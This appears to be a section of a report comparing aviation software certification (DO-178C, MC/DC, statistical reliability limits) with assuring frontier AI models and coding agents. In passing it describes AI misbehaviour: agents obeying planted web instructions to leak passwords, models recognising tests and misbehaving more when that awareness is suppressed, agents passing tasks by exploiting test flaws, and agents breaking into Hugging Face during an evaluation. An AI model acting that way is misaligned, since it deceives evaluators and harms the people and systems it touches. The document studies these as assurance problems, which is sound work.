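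The FAA offers these ratings as examples and still expects a separate assessment of each aircraft. It has repeatedly debated one of them, the catastrophic rating for misleading readings on more than one engine, and has kept it. An engine display that reads too high during take-off can cause an aircraft to run off the end of the runway. But the participants in that debate agree on what the display is for and can work out what would happen on the runway.

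### The same exercise for a coding agent

Suppose a company sells a coding agent built on a frontier model. The agent's stated function is to change a customer's software as instructed, run the tests, and fetch documentation and ready-made code from the internet. Engineers can list failure conditions, but each one covers a huge range of effects.

| Failure condition | A mild case | A severe case |
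|---|---|---|
| The agent stops working | A programmer loses an afternoon | A hospital can't repair its records system during an outage |
| It writes code with a security flaw | The flaw is in a hobby website | The flaw is in software that thousands of companies install |
| It does something nobody asked for | It deletes a temporary file | It deletes a live customer database |
| It obeys instructions planted in a web page | It adds a pointless comment | It sends the customer's passwords to a stranger |
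| It does what a malicious user asks | It pesters a small website | It breaks into another company's network |

A statement of a frontier model's function excludes very little, because the model can write code and people can do almost anything on a computer with code. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that engineers can predict the hazards of a specific function from the task and its surroundings. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider every task and every setting. Engineers usually search for hazards with prompts such as "late", "wrong" or "absent", and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding new ones for AI, such as "is a lie". Those prompts would help, but an engineer still needs to know what the right output would have been. McDermid and colleagues note that people can say what a conventional system is deviating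 from because its scope is so narrow.

The severity of each failure then depends on the agent's tools and users. Aviation has a small version of this problem. The FAA gives no severity for a display that pilots also use as a control, because the severity depends on the system they are controlling. Its rating for a display that shows the crew a misleading procedure ranges from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure. An aircraft manufacturer can determine the severity in both cases because it knows which systems and procedures are on the aircraft, but the seller of the coding agent doesn't know what its customers will connect to it.

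In the last row of the table, the agent hasn't malfunctioned. The assessment of the attitude display could assume that the pilots wanted to know the aircraft's orientation, but an assessment of the agent has to account for people who want to do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby list malicious use among the hazards that developers may overlook when they concentrate on the AI's reliability. It's also hard to assign misuse a probability per hour, because attackers choose their timing and change their methods when one fails.

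Finally, users may discover after release that the agent can do something its developer never tested, perhaps because somebody gave it a new tool or better instructions. The developer may not learn of this, and so may not know that its hazard assessment needs updating. Boeing didn't consistently update its hazard assessment for MCAS even though it knew that it had extended the system to low speeds.

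The exercise can't produce an assurance level unless the severity of failure is settled. If an authority assumed the worst and demanded the highest level for every coding agent, an agent that helps a student with homework would need as much evidence as a flight control computer.

### Three ways to restore a boundary

One solution is to certify a particular deployment rather than the general-purpose model. If a bank wants the agent to maintain the software behind its internal reports, engineers could list the ways this might go wrong and agree on what each would cost the bank. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safety case for the whole system on similar grounds, because safety cases have traditionally applied to a specific use in a specific setting. A narrow purpose can also remove hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a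 medical advice system, which does not need to ask its model about chemical weapons and should be unable to do so.

This works for the bank, although somebody would have to reconsider the assessment whenever the model changed. It works less well for society as a whole. If thousands of companies certify deployments of the same model, one hidden fault could affect them all at once, and none of their separate assessments would include that risk. Certification also wouldn't cover criminal use, because criminals won't apply for a certificate.

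The bank could also restrict what the agent is able to do. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* illustrates the idea with a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever the model inside it is. The bank could similarly have the agent work on a sealed-off copy of the software, let it reach only approved internet addresses, and give it no passwords for live systems. An unwanted deletion would then affect only the copy, not the bank's database.

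But a coding agent's output is a program, which leaves the sealed-off copy when the bank uses it. Customers also pay for the freedom that the restrictions take away. And the restrictions have to hold against a capable agent. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in an evaluation, a setting that a developer has strong reason to control. *Position* (2026) argues for limits in the training data, the model's weights and the surrounding system, because each has weaknesses when used alone.

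The third approach defines hazards by capability, as developers do in their safety frameworks. A developer might set thresholds for a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or for its ability to escape human control. This is the only one of the three approaches that works before anyone knows how people will use the model, and it includes misuse from the start.

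McDermid and colleagues point out that these thresholds are neither hazards nor failure modes in the traditional sense. They compare them to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks", such as an engine that bursts and throws out fragments that cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The comparison is useful because a burst engine also causes many different failures at once. But a capability threshold doesn't specify what would happen in a given setting or how often engineers could tolerate it. In early 2025, McDermid and colleagues noted that tens of percent of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeded in tests, whereas traditional targets allow at most one unsafe failure in a million. They added that nobody could judge whether the AI figure was acceptable without knowing the context of use.

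For the coding agent, a cyber threshold would cover the break-in but not the deleted database, because deleting a database requires no dangerous skill. An authority would therefore need to assess both the model's dangerous capabilities and each important deployment, with restrictions to keep the deployment assessments manageable.

### Simpler guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend enforcing such restrictions by surrounding the AI with "guards", simpler components that watch what it does and intervene, so that engineers don't have to trust the model. Engineers can try to prevent faults, contain their effects, or recover after a failure, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to prevent faults in AI to the standard that dangerous systems need, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough.

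For example, an AI might fly a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed area. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it leaves that area. Engineers can assure both systems in the usual way, so the safety argument hardly depends on the AI. Nuclear plants are arranged similarly, but with traditional software throughout. One system runs the plant, another steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down. The safety case depends on the shutdown system. The second system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

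A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to recognise pedestrians, other cars and road signs, which usually takes AI. If the guard relies on the same picture of the road as the AI it is checking, it will miss any pedestrian the AI misses. A simple emergency brake without AI would avoid this problem, but it would brake too often and wouldn't prevent every kind of accident.

A conventional guard can cover parts of the coding agent's job. A short program can block every internet address that isn't on an approved list, or block any deletion from a live database. Other programs can check the agent's code, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that it doesn't matter how an AI produced a design if reliable tools can verify it. But these tools can only check properties that somebody has thought to write down.

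No short program can determine whether a user has a legitimate reason for a request. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a user who asks a model to rewrite a passage. A guard may not be able to determine whether the user is improving their English or plagiarising. They conclude that general rules built into guards cannot provide assurance for general-purpose AI. A guard can enforce a boundary that designers can state simply, but many of the worst misuses depend on meaning and intent. This distinction seems sound, although the report relies on reasoning and examples and doesn't test a guarded agent.

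### Why separate safeguards can fail together

Developers can respond by adding more safeguards. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen the request with one filter and screen the answer with another. If each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 100, it's tempting to multiply the three figures and conclude that only one in a million gets through. For two safeguards, A and B, the correct formula is:

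P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The second factor equals B's ordinary failure rate only if the safeguards fail independently. If nearly all the requests that get past A also get past B, the second factor is close to 1 and B adds almost no protection.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption on ordinary software. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program that would then vote on the answer. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass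 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested 28th version.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

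Some pairs were much worse than the average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times in a million, and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. Independent failures would have coincided about once in three million tests:

0.000323 × 0.000936 ≈ 0.0000003

Versions 8 and 20 failed together on 323 of one million tests. These were all of version 8's failures, so version 20 would have given no protection as a backup.

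The students made similar mistakes because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. For example, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one missed the second of two ways three points can form a straight line. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce such faults.

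The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work. They had originally concluded that several versions may still be better than one, but that the gain may be smaller than the theory of independent failures predicts. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the question is topical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program.

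There is more reason to expect AI safeguards to fail together than there was for the students' programs. Developers may build the filters from the model the filters protect, or train both on much of the same data. Knight and Leveson also used random tests, whereas an attacker searches for a request that gets past every safeguard. A developer who claims a combined failure rate should therefore have to measure it by attacking all the safeguards together.

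Separate versions can still be useful when disagreement triggers a safe action. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railways that ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if the results differed. A coding agent could similarly pause and ask a person whenever two checks gave different results, though this would not catch a request that both checks wrongly approved.

### Whether safety belongs to the model or its use

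If safety depends on the setting, it may be a mistake to call a model itself safe or unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, a safety question makes no sense until somebody specifies the context. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so to reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

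Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay is mainly about misuse, therefore want most defences against it to be outside the model, such as the scanners that already check incoming email. But they accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also want outside teams to test models for new offensive abilities to give defenders early warning, so even on their view somebody has to examine the model itself.

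In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That is fair, but it leaves open which dangers an authority should assess in the model. The best candidates are those that remain when someone obtains the weights. That person can remove the safeguards, so assessing the deployment does not show the authority what they can do.

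Habli and colleagues object that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own. A biological weapon, for example, also requires someone with the intention and the materials. The same is true of explosives, and governments still control who can buy them. The danger depends on how much the model adds to what a malicious person could already do. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought models added little for biological weapons, because the information was already online and the hard part was the laboratory work. Models have improved a lot since then, and one that could guide someone through the laboratory work would remove much of the basis for that judgement.

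Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders shows how the two positions fit together. The company judged a model with fewer safeguards acceptable for some users and not for others, which is a judgement about use. It could act on that judgement only because it kept the weights private. An assessment that relies on restricted access therefore also has to cover protection against theft, since a thief would get the model's capabilities without the restrictions.

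## Testing whether a frontier model can be verified

Once engineers have agreed on which failures matter, they need evidence that the product avoids them. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) describes verification as constantly asking, "are we building the system right?" Verification means checking the product against its requirements, so engineers must first decide what the system should do.

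### From a requirement to a tested line of code

Airliners have ground spoilers, panels on the wings that rise after touchdown so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. Suppose a high-level requirement says that the spoilers must extend automatically after landing if the pilot has armed them. A low-level requirement then has to define "after landing", perhaps as weight on the wheels or wheels that are spinning. A programmer turns this into a line of code:

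extend if armed AND (weight on wheels OR wheels spinning)

Reviewers can trace this line back to the landing requirement. At Level A, testers also use MC/DC to measure how thoroughly their tests exercised the line.

In MC/DC, a condition is a simple true-or-false expression, such as "armed", and a decision is the whole expression that controls what the program does next. Across the tests, every condition and decision must take both values. The tests must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay fixed. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, as NASA's software handbook notes, but four tests are enough here.

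| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot armed the spoilers, so that condition must have changed the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for spinning wheels.

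A weaker measure, condition/decision coverage, only requires each condition and the decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one. Two tests could satisfy it, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. A program with AND typed in place of OR would pass both but fail test 1. MC/DC also remains practical for larger decisions. A decision with 20 conditions has over a million combinations, but 21 tests can often satisfy MC/DC.

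Rushby identifies two further benefits. The requirements must be about as detailed as the code, because tests derived from them have to reach every branch. The tests also reveal code that seems unreachable, which is dangerous because it might still run in circumstances nobody foresaw.

Developers can also prove properties mathematically under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only one. According to Rushby, a developer gets credit for a proof only if the mathematical model represents the software conservatively and the method is sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but won't miss an error.

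But *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. A proof about the spoilers might assume that a sensor always reports weight on the wheels correctly. Neither proofs nor tests help much if the requirement itself is wrong. Rushby reported in 2011 that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements, and none from programming errors.

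### What MC/DC found in a satellite

Some people in aviation complained that MC/DC was expensive and found few errors, but companies did not publish the data that would have settled the matter. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried it on a program of about 6,000 lines that controlled which way HETE-2, a small scientific satellite, pointed. MIT was building the satellite for NASA. They first wrote tests from the specification alone, and these found errors such as a threshold 1,000 times too high. Then they measured which code those tests had missed and wrote more tests to cover it.

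Most of the missed code handled errors, such as bad sensor readings, that the first tests had never simulated. The new tests showed that an invalid magnetometer setting crashed the program, and that the software threw away the data from every sun sensor when one reported an error. This was sensible during a brief interruption but not if the sensor had failed permanently.

Another error arose after programmers changed how the software recorded whether the satellite's solar paddles were open. Parts of the program still checked for the old value, so it used the wrong figures for how the satellite's mass was distributed. The effect was too small for the first tests to reveal.

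Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a weaker measure would not have been enough, but their evidence for this is thin. The one error that only MC/DC could catch would have done no damage, and decision coverage, a simpler measure, could also have revealed the paddle error. Only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, so the two measures required similar tests. The study covers only one program, but it makes a good case for finding out what tests have missed.

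### Three billion hours without a failure

A manufacturer can't avoid this work by running the finished software for a long time and counting failures. A short calculation shows that such testing can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

Suppose software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is:

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

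To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need a run so long that software with that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years on one unit. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 34 years, and one failure would mean the test no longer supported the claim.

Butler and Finelli derive this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by assuming that inputs arrive steadily and that each has the same small chance of causing a failure. They conclude that statistical methods can't establish such low failure rates in any practical amount of time.

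Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. Someone with no prior opinion of a piece of software who sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, they would have to see a billion first, or start with very strong reasons to trust the software.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. By the 40th failure of one command and control system, testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated average time between failures. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times that average, which had grown by then. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair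 can also introduce a new fault, which testers can rule out only with another long run.

Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show that a system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during ten hours. A flight control system with ten inputs a second would need over a million years, while a system with one input a day would need about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second.

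Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He doesn't expect standards to require this, because it won't always be practical, so developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 does highly recommend statistical testing at SIL 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

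Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but with more tests, the main doubt becomes whether testers can trust the simulation and the "oracle", the method they use to decide whether each result is correct. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

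Aviation uses evidence about the development process in place of the missing measurements. Littlewood and Strigini consider this evidence insufficient for such strict targets. They would prefer an authority to acknowledge its limited confidence. It could then refuse the system or openly accept a less strict requirement as a political decision about risk.

### Three million good answers

The same formula applies to a language model if prompts replace hours. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p per prompt, testers need about 3/p representative prompts without a failure.

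Three million clean results therefore support a failure rate of at most one in a million, which still allows up to 1,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. Some of those failures could be serious. Supporting a limit of one failure a year at that volume would take over a trillion prompts without a failure.

A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so running three million prompts need not take long. Judging the answers is harder, and the developer would probably give most of that work to another model. If that model missed one dangerous answer in ten at random, the test result would be only slightly weaker. But if it always missed a particular kind of danger, running more prompts wouldn't reveal it.

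The prompts must also be representative, so they must resemble real requests and appear in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability varies a great deal from one user to another. They added that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A model's users change constantly. A developer that tests a model on last year's conversations would learn little about how it will behave next year with access to a company's email.

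Attackers make the problem worse because someone who finds one prompt that produces a harmful response can send it repeatedly and publish it for others. The average failure rate across ordinary users doesn't measure this risk. Small changes in wording may be enough to get past a refusal. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%.

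Levy and Perl's proposal for statistical certification avoids part of this problem by limiting what the certificate covers. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of input variations, such as different amounts of glare on a car's camera. The RoMA tool generates many slightly altered versions of an image and records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer for each. If those scores follow a bell curve, RoMA uses it to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer.

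RoMA worked well on small collision-avoidance networks, where researchers could calculate the true failure probability. Its estimates were within 1% of that probability and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But with language models, random typing errors often produced scores that did not follow a bell curve. The estimates could still be accurate in those cases, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

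Very strict targets also remain out of reach. Levy and Perl use one in a billion as the target for a car's emergency braking system. They combine results from many images using Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average from a sample is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the number of images needed is:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

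At a billion images a second, this would take about 73 years. Levy and Perl call their braking example a proof of concept and say full validation would require a deployed system. Their method also doesn't cover attackers or inputs outside the chosen range. It could be useful for a pedestrian detector with a modest reliability target, but it's poorly suited to a model that accepts any text from anyone.

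### Proving properties of a neural network

A proof would avoid the need for sampling. Levy and Perl describe how Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of a neural network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Such a verifier takes a region of inputs, such as a range of distances and speeds for another aircraft. It tries either to prove that the network's output is acceptable throughout that region or to find a case where it isn't. The problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

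Levy and Perl say this makes proof impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That limit fits early exact methods better than newer ones. The newer methods calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs, and examine a region more closely only when those bounds are too loose. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the largest language models with published weights have around a trillion, and a typical competition problem only involves checking whether small changes to a given image could change its label.

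Better tools may close some of that gap, but somebody still has to specify the property to be proved. A tool might show that changing a comma in one prompt cannot change the answer, but an authority would learn almost nothing from this about other prompts. Nobody knows how to express "never helps anyone plan a cyberattack" as a rule about the numbers going into and out of a network.

### Looking inside the model

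MC/DC is of little use for testing a neural network. The source code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a few prompts could cover nearly all the code's decisions. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which contain no lines or decisions for testers to count.

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed measuring the share of neurons that tests activate. But *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that pursuing higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. The HETE-2 study suggests why coverage is less useful for neural networks than for conventional code. When tests missed a piece of the satellite's code, Dupuy and Leveson could see that it handled a failed sensor and write a test for that failure. A single neuron rarely has such a clear purpose, so testers who learn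 that they missed one may not know what to test next.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the patterns inside a network represent. If examiners could read a model's plans from those patterns, they would have something closer to a code review. Researchers can already identify some patterns and alter a model's behaviour by changing them. But examiners who only partly understand a model could find one dangerous mechanism without ruling out others, whereas a developer working to Level A is expected to account for all the code.

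### When a model recognises a test

Developers therefore rely heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. Evaluations can provide good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because better instructions or tools might bring out an ability that the tests missed.

Even the score can be ambiguous. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks properly, passes another 20 by exploiting flaws in the tests, and fails the rest. Its success rate is 60% if the testers count the exploits as failures, 80% if they count them as successes, and 75% if they discard those tasks. An authority that set a limit of 70% would have to specify how to count the exploits.

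A more serious problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Engineers gave Volkswagen's diesel cars a similar ability by programming them to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since people have written a great deal about how they test AI.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked several models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

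In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said without being asked that it might be in a test, according to Anthropic's system card for the model (2025). The share of tests it recognised could be higher, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

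This undermines the calculation with three million prompts, because if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a perfect score shows only how it behaves in tests. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real requests. This is much harder to do for an agent that might attack computer networks, because a fully realistic test would need real targets.

### Guarantees and missing specifications

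*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers provide quantitative safety guarantees instead of relying mainly on tests. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions would affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. In some versions, the verifier checks each plan or program the AI proposes, so nobody has to prove anything about the network itself.

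Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would need a far more detailed model of human biology than any available. A proof about a machine also holds only while the machine matches its description, so inspectors would have to keep checking that it does.

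Littlewood and Strigini raised a similar problem with ordinary software in 1993. They noted that engineers in other fields can allow for an imperfect model by adding a safety margin, such as making a beam stronger than the calculations require. It's much less clear how to add a margin to software.

These objections apply more strongly to some uses than to others. A proof that a program never reads outside its own memory mostly requires an exact description of the programming language and the computer. A proof that a drone will stay inside a fixed area also requires a model of its motors, its sensors and the wind. A proof that a chatbot would never manipulate anyone would require a mathematical theory of how people respond to what they read.

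The first two kinds could take much less work if AI wrote the proofs. A small, well-understood program can check every step of a formal proof, so the proof's author doesn't have to be trustworthy. A company could require its coding agent to supply a proof with each critical piece of code, and could use AI to prove properties of the guards around the agent. This strengthens the case for Guaranteed Safe AI wherever the main obstacle is the labour of writing proofs.

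A proof helps much less when nobody can write the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI could supply a flawless proof that it does, because the specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

That omission is easy to spot because everyone knows what sorting means. AI could also draft specifications for harder problems, but somebody would have to judge whether they captured what people wanted. Experienced aircraft engineers get requirements wrong even for systems with a narrow purpose. An authority could therefore reasonably demand proofs for an agent's guards, or for code the agent writes for a flight computer, long before anyone could supply a proof for the model itself.

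## Deciding what evidence about process can prove

When nobody can measure how rarely software fails, an authority can still examine how developers built it. This is called process-based assurance. DO-178C relies on it because the available methods of estimating software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (DO-178C, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). IEC 61508 relies on it for systematic failures.

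The inference from process to safety has three steps:

1. A disciplined team makes fewer mistakes and catches more of them, so the finished software contains fewer faults.
2. Software with fewer faults fails less often.
3. Software that rarely departs from its requirements keeps people safe.

Each step sounds like common sense, but the standards depend on each one holding very strongly. When the target for an aircraft function is one failure in a billion hours, careful work has to make the software much more than somewhat better.

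### From fewer faults to rarer failures

Suppose a program contains one dangerous fault that would cause a failure λ times per hour on average. Testers run the program for T hours under realistic conditions and fix the fault if it shows itself. The chance that it escapes is e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is λe^(−λT). If the fault causes failures often, the testers have probably found it, and if it hardly ever causes one, it adds little. The worst case is in between, at λ = 1/T. For a program that starts with N such faults, this gives:

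expected failure rate ≤ N / (2.718 × T)

With one fault and 10,000 hours of testing, the limit is about one failure in 27,000 hours. Halving the number of faults only halves the limit. To bring it down to one in a billion hours, N would have to average 0.000027, which means that only about one program in 37,000 could contain a dangerous fault. This is a worst case, and real software may do much better, but it shows that process evidence at the standards' highest levels has to justify near certainty that the software has no dangerous faults.

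Certified software still has faults. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes applying static analysis, which examines code without running it, to safety systems that assessors had already certified. In one widely used process automation system, the tool produced 2,462 warnings. Analysts sorted through them and found eight significant problems in about 120,000 lines of code, four of which affected only diagnostics. That rate, 0.07 per thousand lines, is exceptionally low by the industry's usual measure.

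One of the eight faults was in a timer. The processor copied the clock's value in two halves, and if the clock ticked over between them, the recorded start time could be about 65 seconds in the future. Stroud calculated that this would happen about once in 20.8 years on one device, so ordinary testing would probably miss it. But a site with 60 devices would see it about every four months. How often people meet a failure therefore depends on how many copies are running as well as on the number of faults.

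### The safety record of certified avionics

By 2014, more than 22,000 certified jet aircraft were in service, and nobody had blamed software failure for the loss of one carrying passengers. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, called this "comforting and surprising". This record is the best evidence that DO-178B works, although it leaves out a lot.

How much the safety record of certified software proves depends on what counts as a software failure. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, and its software delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust because the sensors did not yet show that the aircraft was firmly on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and burned, and two people died. Daniels cites the accident as a case where software correctly implemented an unsafe requirement. The 737 MAX crashes were also of this kind. A record that excludes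 such accidents supports the claim that certified software meets its requirements, but it doesn't show that such software is safe.

Pilots also recover aircraft when automation goes wrong. When a faulty sensor unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight near Perth, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that the industry has relied on its automation less than it supposed, in which case crews deserve some of the credit for the safety record.

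Even a perfect record would not show that the standard caused it. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that careful companies might both follow the standard and build good software, without one causing the other. Several participants at a workshop they organised in 2014 thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Graydon and Holloway add that a standard may work better for past systems than for new ones with more complex or autonomous functions, which is the most relevant doubt for AI.

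Better data could settle some of this, but Daniels knew of no public figures on defects at any DO-178B level. He proposed an experiment in which one team would verify open-source software, such as OpenSSL, to Level D. A second team would verify the same software to Level C, then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Researchers could record the defects found and the effort spent at each stage. This would at least test whether verifying to the stricter levels finds more defects.

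### The C-130J comparison

Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence company, reported one comparison of levels in the defence software journal CrossTalk in 2003. Static analysis of military aircraft software had found no discernible difference between code developed to Level A and code developed to Level B. He concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies for static analysis to find. The programming language seemed to matter much more than the level. The worst C program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, while Ada averaged 25 and SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for mathematical checking, averaged 4. Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

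Daniels quoted the result without objection in 2014, but in a 2019 mailing-list discussion, *Thorough Test Suite?*, he explained why it could not support a conclusion about DO-178B. The code came from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and Daniels had led one of the teams that analysed it. Most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification, according to Daniels (2019). The analysts also counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. Chapman (2019) asked whether his objection applied to all the code or only to the parts Daniels's firm had examined. Daniels replied in the same discussion that some of it might have been fully verified, but not the majority.

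He was recalling the work more than twenty years later, but he did the analysis, and his account is reason enough not to rely on the comparison. Better data might not have shown much difference either, since the two levels share nearly all their objectives. A similar number of anomalies at both levels would not show whether the work they have in common was useful.

One case in Daniels's account may be better evidence than the comparison, because the process requirements gave an examiner grounds to refuse a bad product before it flew. Daniels analysed the C program that had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its design did not match the requirements, and its code did not match the design. He was told that the supplier had never written safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The designated engineering representative rejected the program, and another company supplied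 a replacement.

### Reconstructing the argument behind DO-178C

John McDermid, who later compared aircraft methods with those for frontier models, asked in *Software Safety* (2001) whether anyone could show that risk falls as the required level rises. He preferred evidence about the product, organised around the specific ways the software could cause harm. But he accepted that neither this nor evidence about process could readily show that developers had reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

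Assessors who apply the standards have similar doubts. In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), they concluded from their own cases that there is "little hope" of determining at delivery whether a system is fit for safe use. They expected better standards to make learning after delivery less costly. Readers can't check their examples, which confidentiality agreements kept vague.

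In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a mailing-list exchange from February 2025, one participant asked for evidence that following a process leads to reliable code. Another pointed to the project histories of Praxis, a British firm that uses formal methods. The reply was that such successes show that reliable software is possible, but not that another company would get the same result by following the same standard.

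DO-178C lists what developers must show but does not explain how those objectives together justify confidence. Its committee published short reasons for some objectives but no overall argument. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Michael Holloway at NASA worked from the text of the standard and began by identifying the assumptions behind the guidance and its claims about test coverage. He and Patrick Graydon then wrote out the whole argument as an assurance case, which states a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them.

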